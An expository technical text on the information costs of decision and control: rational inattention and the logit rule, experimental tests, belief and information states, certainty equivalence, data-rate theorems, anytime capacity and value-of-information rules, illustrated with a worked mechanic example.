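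An optimal decision-maker never pays for two signals that lead to the same action, because he would be paying for a distinction he does not use. Each action therefore goes with a single posterior, and the cost depends only on how actions vary with the state. With λ = 1/β, the best rule is the one derived above:

p(a | s) = p(a) exp(u(s, a)/λ) / Σ_b p(b) exp(u(s, b)/λ).

If the actions look alike beforehand, their frequencies p(a) are equal and cancel, leaving the multinomial logit formula. Economists commonly use this formula to predict how people choose between products or means of transport. Matějka and McKay note that Shannon had already derived it in 1959 for an engineering problem.

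When one action looks better beforehand, prior beliefs affect the choice. Suppose the mechanic's machine is in an even state nine times in ten. If he always makes repair A, he loses 0.1 on average. Avoiding all loss takes h(0.1) = 0.469 bits. The first bits he buys save the most, 1 / log₂ 9 = 0.315 units of loss per bit, so if a bit costs more than that, he does not look at the machine. If a bit costs 0.2, he buys 0.273 bits and makes repair A 93 per cent of the time. His posterior probability of an even state is then 0.97 when he makes repair A and 0.03 when he makes repair B.

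The rule also avoids a fault that Debreu pointed out in the ordinary logit formula in 1960. In an example based on one by Matějka and McKay, a train has a utility of ½, and a bus has a utility of 1 if it is fast and 0 if it is slow, with equal probability. If λ is ¼, a traveller takes the bus 88 per cent of the time when it is fast and 12 per cent when it is slow. Suppose a second bus, of a different colour, runs at the same speed as the first. Ordinary logit treats it as a new option, which raises the chances of taking either bus to 94 and 21 per cent. A rationally inattentive traveller knows that the buses are equivalent, so the chances stay at 88 and 12 per cent.

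### Is mutual information the right cost?

With a mutual-information cost, the optimal rule depends on the state only through the utilities of the actions. If a person wins a prize for correctly saying whether most of the balls on a screen are red, the model predicts the same error rate whether there are slightly more red balls than blue or nearly all are red. *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) calls this unrealistic where similar states are harder to tell apart, and proposes costs that can reflect the distance between states. A result of Caplin, Dean and Leahy, discussed in *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021), shows that among costs equal to the expected fall in an uncertainty function, only mutual information treats all states with the same utilities alike.

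When cost is measured by mutual information, each repeated measurement also costs less than the one before. With equal priors, the first reading of the faulty lamp supplies 0.278 bits and the second only 0.182, and the total can never exceed the one bit of parity. *The Cost of Information* (2018) proposes a cost that adds up Kullback–Leibler divergences between pairs of states, with weights that can be higher for states that are closer together. Under this cost, a second independent reading costs as much as the first. The paper aims to model the cost of generating information, which it distinguishes from the cost of processing it, Sims's subject. For a mechanic, running a test twice is a cost of generating information, and remembering the results is a cost of processing it.

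Another difficulty is that an instrument's cost depends on its user's beliefs. The same lamp provides 0.105 bits instead of 0.278 when even states occur nine times in ten. *Experimental Cost of Information* (Denti, Marinacci and Rustichini, 2022) shows that many costs defined on posteriors are inconsistent with a model in which each experiment has its own cost. This is a particular problem in games, where one player's beliefs depend on what the others do.

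*Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2018) reports four laboratory experiments that tested the theory. Subjects saw a screen of red and blue balls and chose between actions whose payoffs depended on how many were red. They had no time limit, so anyone who found counting effortless could have made the best choice every time.

Dean and Neligh's first experiment tested whether people adjust their attention at all. Suppose one option always pays 50, and a second pays 55 in state 1 and 40 in state 2. The states are equally likely, and so little is at stake that a person may just take the 50 without finding out the state. Adding a third option that pays 0 in state 1 and 100 in state 2 makes it worth finding out, and someone who learns that it is state 1 will then take the 55. The third option can therefore make the second more popular, which cannot happen if people choose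 according to randomly varying tastes. The subjects showed this effect.

The second experiment varied the reward for a correct answer. The choices of 81 per cent of subjects did not depart significantly from the general theory, which allows any cost of information. According to lecture slides from Columbia University, another 2 per cent failed to choose the best action given what they had apparently learned, and 17 per cent divided their attention between problems in a way that no cost could explain.

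Costs proportional to mutual information fared worse. They imply that the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer rises in proportion to the reward. According to the slides, average accuracy rose from 67 per cent at the first of the four reward levels to about 75 per cent at the last, which raised the log-odds by only about 60 per cent. Dean and Neligh report that subjects typically responded less to rewards than mutual information predicts. In the fourth experiment, subjects were also better at telling 60 red balls from 50 than at telling 51 from 50, although the payoffs gave them no reason to be.

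The third experiment varied the prior. The mutual-information model predicts that small changes in the prior affect how often each action is chosen but not the posteriors behind the actions, and the evidence for this was mixed. Dean and Neligh also cite a market experiment by Ambuehl and colleagues that supported two of the model's other predictions.

Matějka and McKay defend mutual information as a measure of cost by imagining a person who gathers information through yes-or-no questions, with a cost proportional to the expected number of questions. This defence relies on the coding theorem, so it is strongest when questions can cover many decisions at once. A mechanic with one machine must ask a whole number of questions, even if the mutual information is 0.531 bits. They also point out that the logit rule holds if the total cost is any smooth increasing function of mutual information, with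 λ as the cost of one more unit. Such a function could explain the weak response to rewards, but not the effect of distance. Dean and Neligh's best-fitting models needed changes to account for both.

Polson and Zantedeschi (2025), in *Rational Inattention*, offer a different justification. They consider a forecaster whose score depends only on the probability given to what happened. If the score also rewards honesty, it must be logarithmic, and entropy follows from it. This explains why entropy suits a forecaster, but it does not show that the effort a person spends counting balls is proportional to the bits gained.

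The better fit of the more flexible costs is weaker evidence than it may seem. In *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) prove that if the cost can take a general enough form, rational inattention under one fixed prior can reproduce the choice probabilities of any model that adds random noise to utilities. Choices made under a single prior therefore cannot identify the cost, so experiments need to vary priors and rewards, as Dean and Neligh did.

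People may also misjudge their own attention costs. Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *Is Attention Produced Optimally*, asked subjects how much they would pay to make a task easier. Subjects offered more when accuracy earned a higher reward, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they had known their attention costs. Experience and feedback did not always correct this. A cost inferred from people's choices may therefore be the cost they expect, which can differ from the actual cost.

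## What must a controller remember as it acts over time?

So far the mechanic has looked at a machine once and acted once. If he looks after it for months, his record of readings and repairs grows every day, and he will want to replace it with a summary that doesn't grow. He must be able to choose today's repair using only the summary. He must also be able to work out tomorrow's summary from today's summary and tomorrow's reading, because he will no longer have the record.

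Suppose that each morning he reads the faulty lamp, which shows the parity correctly with probability 0.8, and then chooses repair A or B. Neither repair affects the parity, which stays the same overnight with probability 0.9. Even and odd states are equally likely at the start.

| Readings so far | Probability of even | Best repair today | Probability of even if tomorrow's light is red | Best repair then |
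|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.80 | A | 0.42 | B |
| Green, green | 0.92 | A | 0.56 | A |

If he writes down only "repair A", his note is decision-sufficient today in both cases. But if the light is red tomorrow, he won't be able to work out from the note which repair to make.

### Two conditions for a summary

Let Hₙ be the record of readings and actions available on day n, and Tₙ a summary of that record. *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) calls Tₙ an information state if it meets two conditions for every possible record and action.

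1. It gives the same expected loss today as the full record: E[ℓ(Sₙ, Aₙ) | Hₙ, Aₙ] = E[ℓ(Sₙ, Aₙ) | Tₙ, Aₙ].
2. It predicts its own next value as well as the full record does: p(Tₙ₊₁ | Hₙ, Aₙ) = p(Tₙ₊₁ | Tₙ, Aₙ).

To show that such a summary loses nothing, we work backwards from the last day. On that day, the first condition makes the expected loss of each action depend only on the summary. Now suppose that the lowest achievable total loss from day n+1 onwards depends only on Tₙ₊₁. On day n, the total for an action is its expected loss today plus the average of the lowest total from tomorrow onwards. For each action, the first condition makes today's expected loss depend only on Tₙ, and the second condition does the same for the average. The best action on day n and the total it achieves therefore depend only on Tₙ, so the same argument applies to each earlier day.

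The second condition holds if the mechanic can calculate the new summary from the old one, his action and the new reading, and can predict that reading as well from the old summary as from the full record.

### The belief state

The belief state is the posterior over the current state given all past observations and actions. Suppose the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action, and each reading depends only on the state at the time. If b is today's belief, a is today's action and x is tomorrow's reading, tomorrow's belief is

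b′(s′) = p(x | s′) Σₛ p(s′ | s, a) b(s) / c,

where c makes the probabilities sum to 1. The sum allows for the change of state overnight, and the factor in front of it is Bayes' rule.

With two green lights in a row, the mechanic's belief in an even state changes as follows:

- The first green light raises it from 0.5 to 0.8.
- Overnight it falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.
- The second green light raises it to 0.74 × 0.8 / (0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2), or about 0.92.

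Because the parity can change, the more recent reading counts for more. Green then red gives 0.42, while red then green gives 0.58, so the number of green lights is not a sufficient statistic. If the parity could not change, a green and a red would cancel out in either order, and two green lights would give 0.94.

The belief state meets both conditions because today's expected loss is Σₛ b(s) ℓ(s, a), the update uses only b, a and x, and the constant c is the probability of the new reading. Subramanian and colleagues trace the use of the belief state in control to Åström's 1965 work and relate their own definition to Striebel's sufficient statistics for control, from the same year.

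The update formula contains the action taken but not the rule that selected it. Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) note in *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* that the probabilities of the current state given the record are therefore the same under every policy. The mechanic can first work out how to update his belief, then decide how to act on it. Finding the best way to act is still PSPACE-hard, and the running time of most exact algorithms grows exponentially with the numbers of states and observations.

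### When an estimate is enough

A belief over a continuous state could need infinitely many numbers, but in one important case a single estimate is enough. Suppose the mechanic has to keep a part near position 0 on a rail. Each day he moves it by Aₙ, and a random disturbance moves it further:

Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ + Aₙ + Wₙ, with readings Xₙ = Sₙ + Vₙ.

The starting position, the disturbances W and the reading errors V are independent and normally distributed. His posterior is then always normal, so a mean m and a variance v describe it completely. If W has variance 1 and V has variance 2, the variance before the next reading is u = v + 1, and after the reading it is

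v′ = 2u / (u + 2).

This formula contains neither the reading nor the action. Starting from a variance of 4, the mechanic can calculate the next three, 1.43, 1.10 and 1.02, before he takes any reading. Only the mean depends on the readings and actions, so it serves as the belief state. The same holds in any linear system with normal noise, where a covariance matrix takes the place of the variance.

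This is true whatever the loss. A quadratic loss gives a stronger result, because the expected value of S² is m² + v, and the mechanic can't affect v. If his daily loss is S² + A², his best long-run rule is to move the part back by 0.618 of its estimated distance from 0, the same fraction he would use if he could see the part exactly. This is called certainty equivalence, which Bozkurt and colleagues describe as applying the best policy for a visible state to the mean estimate.

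**Estimation and control therefore separate.** The noise determines the weight he gives each reading, which settles at ½ here, and the loss determines the fraction 0.618. A less accurate sensor would change the weight but not the fraction. The result assumes linear dynamics, normal noise, quadratic loss, known coefficients and a controller who remembers everything he has observed and done. It can fail when a later controller does not know what an earlier one knew, as in Witsenhausen's counterexample.

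Outside these conditions, a controller who treats his best guess as the truth can do badly. Suppose the mechanic believes with probability 0.8 that the machine is in an even state, and opening it to check adds a loss of 0.05. Checking reduces his total expected loss from 0.2 to 0.05, but a mechanic who treated the even state as certain would never open the machine. Bozkurt and colleagues mention that certainty equivalence is unsuitable when sensing adds to the loss. They also bound the extra loss from using it when small differences in the state have only small effects on losses and transitions. If those effects are at most proportional to the difference, the bound is proportional to the largest expected distance between the estimate and the state.

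### What a fixed loss lets the controller forget

The belief state is enough for any loss, so it often contains more than a particular loss requires. Suppose the mechanic has a second faulty lamp that shows whether the state is above 1, and this part of the state changes independently of the parity. The belief state must then include both the probability that the state is even and the probability that it is above 1. But if he only chooses between repairs A and B, the probability that the state is even is enough. He can use it to calculate the expected loss of each repair and to predict the probability's next value, although not the second lamp's reading. Subramanian and colleagues use a similar example, in which one component of the state does not affect the reward, to show that an information state need not predict observations.

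This works only if the two parts of the state are independent. Suppose the mechanic can now see the state each morning, and the state changes overnight as follows.

| State | Stays the same | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | to 1 with probability 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | to 0 with probability 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | to 3 with probability 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | to 2 with probability 0.1 |

A bisimulation is a grouping of states in which all members of a group have the same loss for each action and the same probability of moving into each group. To find the coarsest one, we start by grouping states with equal losses, which separates the even states from the odd ones. We then separate 0 from 2, because 2 is more likely to become odd, and then 1 from 3, because one can return to 0 and the other to 2. A summary that predicts the losses therefore has to distinguish all four states, although each day's loss depends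 only on parity. If state 2 were as stable as the others, parity would be enough.

The same method applies to partially observed systems if we treat each possible record as a state, as *Common Information based Approximate State Representations in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out.

The conditions for bisimulation and information states are sufficient for optimal action but not necessary, because they require preserving the expected loss of every action, even bad ones. If a repair C always worked, the mechanic could use it every day and remember nothing. But an empty memory would not be an information state, because it does not give the expected losses of repairs A and B.

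The controller can also use a simpler model of how the system changes. A model is value-equivalent to the real system, for a given set of plans and a given set of functions of the state, if it predicts the same expected loss today and the same expected value of each function tomorrow. For example, suppose a machine's wear rises each day by 0 or 2, with equal probability. A model in which wear always rises by 1 is value-equivalent if future costs are proportional to wear. But the model is misleading if the machine breaks when its wear reaches 10, because a machine with a wear of 8 has a 50% chance of breaking the next day and the model predicts that it won't. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise holds that a model only has to capture the properties relevant to its purpose.

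### An approximate summary

Subramanian and colleagues also allow summaries that meet the two conditions only approximately. Let ε be the largest error in the expected loss that a summary predicts for any one day. Let η be the largest total variation distance between the predicted and actual distributions of the next summary. If the actual and predicted daily losses lie between 0 and 1 and the task lasts N days, their theorem implies that planning with the summary raises the expected total loss by at most

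2Nε + N(N − 1)η.

For ten days with ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001, the bound is 0.29. Errors in predicting the next summary matter more over long periods because each one affects the estimated losses on all later days. The factor of 2 is there because the summary may make the chosen policy look better than it is and the best policy look worse. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) proves a similar bound for controllers who want to limit the worst outcome instead of the average.

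A program can learn such a summary from data by reducing these two errors, even when it does not know the probabilities needed to compute a belief state. In some problems, an exact summary does not require those probabilities either. Subramanian and colleagues describe a machine whose condition is visible only when someone stops it to inspect it. Its condition after the last inspection or repair and the time since then together form an information state, whatever the rate of wear.

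### Many goals require a model of transitions

Other results show when a controller must have a detailed model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study an agent that can pursue many goals in the same environment. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the length of its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

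Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices are then enough to estimate the probability P of every transition, meaning the chance that a given action in a given state leads to another given state. The error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method offers the agent either-or goals. Suppose we want the probability that a machine in state 0 is still there after repair A. The agent can succeed if the machine stays in state 0 at most k times in 50 tries, or if it stays there more than k times, but it must commit to one of these outcomes with its first action. A perfect agent chooses whichever is likelier. If 45 is the smallest k for which it chooses "at most k", the probability is close to 45/50 = 0.9. Each try uses two sub-goals and the first action uses one, so this takes a depth of 101. The error is then at most 0.042 for a perfect agent and 0.06 for one with a failure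 rate of ½.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities don't change over time, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the current state and doesn't choose at random. Even then, the agent may know little about rare events. For a transition with probability 0.001, the error bound at depth 101 is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability.

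**The range of goals matters as much as the agent's skill.** Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover such a model from an agent that is optimal only for one-step goals. Its choices might show that repair A is more likely than repair B to leave the machine even, but not whether the chances are 2 and 1 per cent or 99 and 98 per cent. Wentworth's theorem also depended on a rich set of tasks. Richens and colleagues recover the model from choices alone, so two agents that always make the same choices give the same model, even if they work differently inside.

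*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize their choices, provided their failure rate is below ½. The error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The paper also extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that are competent at a smaller set of goals.

### How quickly old readings lose their value

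A controller may also be able to forget old readings when the state keeps changing. Suppose the mechanic remembers only the last few colours, and even and odd states are equally common in the long run.

| Readings remembered | Wrong repairs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% |
| 2 | 20.0% |
| 3 | 17.7% |
| 4 | 17.2% |
| 5 | 16.9% |

A second reading doesn't help, because the controller should follow the newer one whenever the two differ. With three readings, it should follow the majority. After that, each older reading helps less. *Near Optimal Approximations and Finite Memory Policies for POMPDs with Continuous Spaces* (2024) gives error bounds for controllers that compress their records in similar ways.

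Shaiderman and Solan (2026), in *Value of Information in Dynamic Decision Making*, prove a related result for a searcher following a target that moves at random among k places. Each day she guesses where it is and learns only whether she was right, and only her guess on the last day counts. If the target's movements are ergodic, meaning that it can eventually reach every place from every other and does not move in a fixed cycle, the value of her problem approaches the same limit whatever she believed at the start, and the difference shrinks geometrically with the number of days.

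The mechanic's machine also has this property. If he knows that its state is even today and takes no more readings, his probability of an even state is 0.9 for tomorrow and 0.55 for ten days from now, because the distance from ½ shrinks by a fifth each day. But if the parity switched every night, the system would not be ergodic, and he could work out the parity on any later day from today's state.

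A searcher's final guess can be less accurate after more days of observation. In an example from Shaiderman and Solan, the target starts in place 1 with probability 2/3. On each later day, it is there with probability 2/3 if it was there the day before and 1/2 if it was not. The searcher's best chance of being right is 66.7 per cent on the first day, 61.1 per cent on the second and 60.2 per cent on the third. The chance falls because her initial knowledge becomes less useful, not because her observations harm her. If the target's starting probabilities equal the long-run ones, a longer search never lowers her best chance of being right.

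### Comparing sources over time

Blackwell's order compares sources of information for a single decision. Renou and Venel (2023), in *Comparing Experiments in Discounted Problems*, extend it to a person who faces the same decision every day and gives each day's result a fixed weight. The weights sum to 1, and the person's actions do not affect the information. Renou and Venel prove that when the state is fixed, we can treat each source as a single experiment that picks a day at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and shows everything the source has revealed by then. One source is better than another in every repeated decision exactly when its single experiment ranks higher in Blackwell's order.

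For example, if two days matter equally, one source might reveal nothing on the first day and the exact state on the second. Another might give only a first-day reading that is right with probability 7/12. The first source is equivalent to a gauge that is blank half the time. It ranks above the second source, so the exact state is worth waiting for in every decision. If the first-day reading were right with probability 0.8, neither source would rank above the other, as with the faulty lamp and the intermittent gauge.

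The ranking of two sources can switch more than once as patience increases. In another of Renou and Venel's examples, one source is better for both a very impatient and a very patient person, while the other is better for someone in between.

When the state changes, someone imitating a source has to match how often its observations occur together with the current state, so the ranking of sources depends on how the state changes. Suppose the mechanic can either open the machine on Monday and see its parity exactly, or use a gauge that is right 98 per cent of the time on both Monday and Tuesday. If the parity never changes, opening the machine is at least as good for every decision. If the parity changes overnight with probability 0.1, what he saw on Monday is right only 90 per cent of the time on Tuesday. Opening the machine then lets him name the parity correctly 95 per cent of the time over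 the two days, compared with at least 98 per cent using the gauge.

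## How many bits per step does control need?

A controller's information goes out of date as the state changes, so the controller needs new bits at every step. If errors grow on their own, no controller can keep the system under control with less than a minimum rate of information. Above that rate, extra bits reduce the loss.

### The rate that keeps a system in bounds

Suppose the rail from the previous section now slopes away from position 0 on both sides, so the part's distance from 0 grows by a factor g > 1 overnight:

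Sₙ₊₁ = gSₙ + Aₙ.

A sensor measures the part's position exactly, but each morning it can send the mechanic only one of M words, which is log₂ M bits. At first he knows only that the part is somewhere in an interval of width w. The sensor divides the interval into M equal pieces and sends the word for the piece that contains the part, which leaves him an interval of width w/M. By the next morning that interval has grown by a factor of g, to width gw/M. His move shifts the interval but doesn't change its width, so the uncertainty shrinks if M is greater than g.

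No other scheme can succeed with fewer words. Over n days the mechanic can receive at most Mⁿ sequences of words, and each sequence leads to one series of moves. The starting positions therefore fall into at most Mⁿ groups, one for each sequence, and at least one group has a total length of w/Mⁿ or more. All positions in a group undergo the same moves, so the distances between them grow by a factor of gⁿ. Two positions in that group therefore end up at least w(g/M)ⁿ apart, a distance that grows without limit if M is less than g.

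**The controller needs more than log₂ g bits per step to reduce the uncertainty.** This is the data-rate theorem for one dimension. If errors double overnight, the controller needs more than 1 bit a day. If g is below 1, the part drifts back towards 0 without any control, and the required rate is zero.

At exactly log₂ g bits per step, the uncertainty stays constant only if nothing disturbs the part. Suppose g = 2 and a disturbance each night adds an unknown amount from an interval of width 1. Each morning, before the sensor's message arrives, the width of the uncertainty is 2/M times the previous morning's width, plus 1.

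| Words | Bits a day | Width of the uncertainty in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | grows by 1 a day |
| 3 | 1.58 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.33 |

Only the average rate has to exceed the threshold. The sensor could send nothing one day and one of five words the next, an average of 1.16 bits a day. Without disturbances, the width would then fall by a fifth every two days.

Normally distributed disturbances can be any size, so no fixed interval is certain to contain the part. Nair and Evans proved in 2004 that the same threshold applies if the aim is to keep the average squared distance finite. The sensor can widen its range after a large disturbance and narrow it later.

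For a linear system with several components, the growth factors g₁, g₂, … are the eigenvalues of the matrix that describes one step. Nair and Evans, and Tatikonda and Mitter in separate work, showed that the rate must exceed

Σ log₂ |gᵢ|, summed over the factors with |gᵢ| > 1.

For example, if errors triple in one direction and halve in another at each step, the controller needs more than log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits per step. The area of the region of uncertainty grows by a factor of only 1.5, so about 0.58 bits per step would keep the area constant, but the region would still stretch without limit in one direction while it shrank in the other.

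### Why capacity is the wrong measure for a noisy link

The sensor's messages may also get lost or garbled. The usual measure of a noisy link is its Shannon capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry bits with an arbitrarily small probability of error when they are coded in long enough blocks. A controller can't wait for long blocks, because the system moves away from its target in the meantime.

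Suppose each message holds a hundred bits, but 30 per cent of messages get lost at random. The capacity is 70 bits a day, seventy times what a doubling system seems to need. For simplicity, treat a message that arrives as showing the exact position. Let v be the average squared uncertainty each morning, p the probability of a loss, and 1 the variance of the nightly disturbance. An arrival removes the old uncertainty, and a loss lets it quadruple, so

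v′ = 4pv + 1.

With p = 0.1, v settles at 1.67, and with p = 0.2 it settles at 5. With p = 0.3 it grows without limit. Long runs of losses are rare, but each additional loss quadruples the squared error while multiplying the probability of the run by only 0.3. The average distance, without squaring, remains finite as long as 2p is below 1, so the same link can be good enough for one loss function but not for another.

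Sahai and Mitter introduced anytime capacity to deal with this. The receiver keeps revising its estimates of all earlier bits, and the probability that a bit sent d steps ago is still wrong must fall at least as fast as 2^(−αd). The anytime capacity at reliability α is the highest rate at which the link can meet this requirement. An uncorrected error from d steps ago has grown by a factor of gᵈ, and its square by g²ᵈ, so keeping squared errors bounded requires α above 2 log₂ g. For a doubling system, the probability must fall by more than a factor of four per step. They proved that, for a scalar system whose sensor knows what the controller received, the link is good enough when its anytime capacity at this reliability exceeds log₂ g, and is not good enough when the capacity is below log₂ g.

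### What better performance costs

Above the threshold, we can ask how many bits a given loss requires. Mutual information between the whole series of states and the whole series of actions would count too much, because actions also affect later states. A mechanic who moved the part at random with his eyes shut would produce plenty of it. Directed information counts only the influence of states on actions:

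I(Sⁿ → Aⁿ) = Σₜ I(S₁, …, Sₜ; Aₜ | A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁).

Each term measures how much information we gain about today's action from the states so far, when we already know the earlier actions. For the blindfolded mechanic, every term is zero. On average, a noiseless link must carry at least as many bits a day as the directed information it supports.

Suppose the disturbances on the rail are normal with variance 1 and the daily loss is S². Let d be the variance of the mechanic's estimate after the day's message. He moves the part so that its expected position tomorrow is 0, and what remains is g times his error plus the new disturbance. The expected loss is therefore D = g²d + 1. This is also the variance of the position before the next message, which has to reduce it from D to d. By the formula for normal variables in R(D), that takes ½ log₂(D/d) bits. Substituting d = (D − 1)/g² gives

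bits per day = log₂ g + ½ log₂(D / (D − 1)).

| Expected daily loss, with g = 2 | Bits a day |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.73 |
| 1.5 | 1.79 |
| 2 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.08 |
| no limit | 1 |

For a single decision, R(D) falls to zero once the permitted loss is high enough, but here it never falls below the 1 bit that stability requires. No number of bits can bring the loss down to 1, because the mechanic can't foresee the next disturbance.

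Kostina and Hassibi proved a lower bound for linear systems with quadratic loss that reduces to this formula in the scalar case. If moving the part adds A² to the daily loss, for example, the loss falls to 4.24 with unlimited bits and to 7.66 with 1.5 bits, but the threshold is still 1 bit. Tanaka and colleagues showed how to compute the least directed information for systems with several components. In their solution, estimation and control still separate, and the limit on information affects only how accurate the estimate is.

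These figures are lower bounds on the bits a real link must carry. The mechanic could approach R(D) by coding many machines together, but he can't combine today's message with next week's, because he needs today's before he acts.

### When a measurement is worth sending

Many sensors send data in packets, and the number of packets then matters more than the number of bits inside them. *Foundations of Value of Information* (Soleymani, Baras and colleagues, 2024) studies when a packet is worth sending. A sensor filters its own noisy readings and decides at each step whether to send its best estimate of the state. A packet arrives one step later, without error. The aim is to minimise the total penalty for sending packets plus a quadratic loss from errors and control effort.

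The problem is hard because the sensor and the controller have different information. When no packet arrives, the controller can infer that there was no large deviation, because the sensor would have sent a packet after one. In general, this inference depends on the sensor's rule for sending packets, and the best rule depends on how the controller responds. The controller's actions may also change how much information it receives later.

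Soleymani and colleagues define the value of a packet as the expected reduction in future loss minus the penalty for sending it, and prove that sending a packet whenever this value is at least zero is part of an optimal solution. The value depends on the mismatch between the sensor's estimate and the controller's. Mismatches of +2 and −2 give a packet the same value, so when no packet arrives, the controller has no reason to shift its estimate in either direction. It can treat its estimate as the truth and apply the usual linear rule. They prove this for systems with several components, without assuming that either the sensor or the controller uses a simple rule.

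The exact value takes a long calculation, so they also give an approximation that ignores the packet's effect on later decisions to send. On the rail, with g = 2 and a daily loss of S² + A², a packet's approximate value is 54.8 times the squared difference between the two estimates, minus the penalty for sending it. With a penalty of 100, the sensor sends a packet when the estimates differ by more than 1.35. They prove that this rule does better than sending a packet at every step.

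In the numerical example, a 0.5 kg cart has to balance an upright 0.2 kg pendulum. Over about 500 steps, the rule sent 13 packets and kept the pendulum considerably steadier than a regular schedule that sent more packets. This result comes from a single simulated run, so the theorem supports the rule much more strongly than the example does. The 13 packets don't show that control needs few bits, because each packet holds real numbers of unlimited precision and its timing also carries information.

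### Charging for information at every step

The rail has a linear structure that most problems lack. In a Markov decision process, the controller sees the current state, and the next state depends only on that state and the action taken. Tishby and Polani, and later Rubin, Shamir and Tishby, added a penalty for information to the Bellman equation, which is used to find the best action by working backwards from the future.

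Let c be the price of a bit, in units of loss, and let p(a) be the overall frequency of action a. If F(s′) is the lowest total cost from tomorrow's state onwards, then action a in state s has the cost

Q(s, a) = ℓ(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) F(s′), summed over s′.

Today's lowest cost is

F(s) = min Σₐ π(a | s) [Q(s, a) + c log₂(π(a | s) / p(a))],

where the minimum is over the probabilities π(a | s) of taking each action. Averaged over the states, the logarithm is the mutual information between state and action. The minimisation is the same as for R(D), with Q in place of the immediate loss, so

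π(a | s) = p(a) 2^(−Q(s, a)/c) / Z(s) and F(s) = −c log₂ Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. If p(a) is unknown, the controller can start with a guess, solve for F, work out how often the resulting policy takes each action, and repeat. But a change of policy also changes which states occur, so the guarantee that the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm reaches a global minimum doesn't automatically carry over.

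Suppose the mechanic's machine is even or odd with equal probability each day it runs, independently of the past. The right repair causes no loss. The wrong one causes a loss of 1 and leaves the machine broken all the next day, which adds another loss of 1. The machine then runs again. Each bit adds ½ to the loss. By symmetry, the mechanic chooses repairs A and B equally often.

On the last day, the right repair costs 0 and the wrong one costs 1. So Z = ½ + ½ × 2⁻² = 0.625, and the mechanic makes the wrong repair with probability 0.125 / 0.625 = 0.2. His total cost for the day is −½ log₂ 0.625 = 0.34. On the day before, the right repair costs 0 + 0.34, while the wrong one costs 1 today and 1 tomorrow. The difference rises from 1 to 1.66, so he looks more carefully. Repeating the calculation for earlier days gives the following figures.

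| Days left | Extra cost of a wrong repair | Wrong repairs | Bits used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 20.0% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 1.66 | 9.1% | 0.56 |
| 3 | 1.57 | 10.2% | 0.52 |
| 4 | 1.58 | 10.1% | 0.53 |
| Many | 1.58 | 10.1% | 0.53 |

The extra cost stays below 2 because he saves the cost of a day's repair and inspection when the machine is broken. He also uses no bits then, since nothing he does makes any difference. When bits are limited, he therefore uses them in the states where a mistake has the worst consequences.

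Sledge, Emigh and Príncipe (2018), in *Guided Policy Exploration for Markov Decision Processes using an Uncertainty-Based Value-of-Information Criterion*, use a similar trade-off to help programs learn. A program limited to few bits has to treat many states alike, which leaves it fewer policies to search, while more bits let it respond to finer differences. They recommend starting with few bits and adding more as the program learns. They also direct the search towards actions whose effects the program predicts badly. In simulations of the arcade games Centipede and Crossy Road, they report that their method found better policies in fewer rounds of play than random exploration did.

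This per-step information term differs from directed information. Suppose a robot crosses a grid by a fixed route of eight moves, four north and four east, with no disturbances. Its position determines its move, and half the moves go each way, so the term in the Bellman equation is 1 bit per move. But a robot that remembers its earlier moves could follow the route without sensing its position, so the directed information is zero. The 1 bit per move applies to a robot with no memory, which has to determine each move from its current position.

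### Information and the reduction of entropy

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, give a bound that doesn't need a loss function. It concerns how far one action can reduce the entropy of a state, from H(S) before the action to H(S′) after it. Open-loop control chooses the action without looking at the state, and closed-loop control may look first. Let M be the largest reduction that any fixed action achieves from any initial distribution of states. **The bound is H(S) − H(S′) ≤ M + I(S;A), so each bit of information reduces the entropy by at most one bit more than open-loop control could.**

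The proof that Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, give later takes four steps:

1. Consider only the occasions when the controller takes action a. The entropy of the state on those occasions is H(S | a), and since the action is fixed, it can reduce this by at most M. So H(S′ | a) ≥ H(S | a) − M.
2. Averaging over the actions gives H(S′ | A) ≥ H(S | A) − M.
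3. Someone who doesn't know which action the controller took is at least as uncertain about the result, so H(S′) ≥ H(S′ | A).
4. Therefore H(S) − H(S′) ≤ H(S) − H(S | A) + M, and H(S) − H(S | A) is I(S;A).

M has to cover every initial distribution, not only the actual one, because a fixed action may work better after the state has been observed. Suppose the four states of the machine are equally likely. One adjustment resets states 0 and 1 to 0 and leaves 2 and 3 alone. Another resets 2 and 3 to 0 but turns 0 into 2 and 1 into 3. Either one, used blindly, reduces the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5. A mechanic who knows whether the state is above 1 can always reach state 0, which removes all 2 bits. His 1 bit of information lets him remove 1.5 bits more than he could blindly. The bound still holds because M is 1, since either adjustment removes a full bit when the only possible states are the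 two it resets and they are equally likely.

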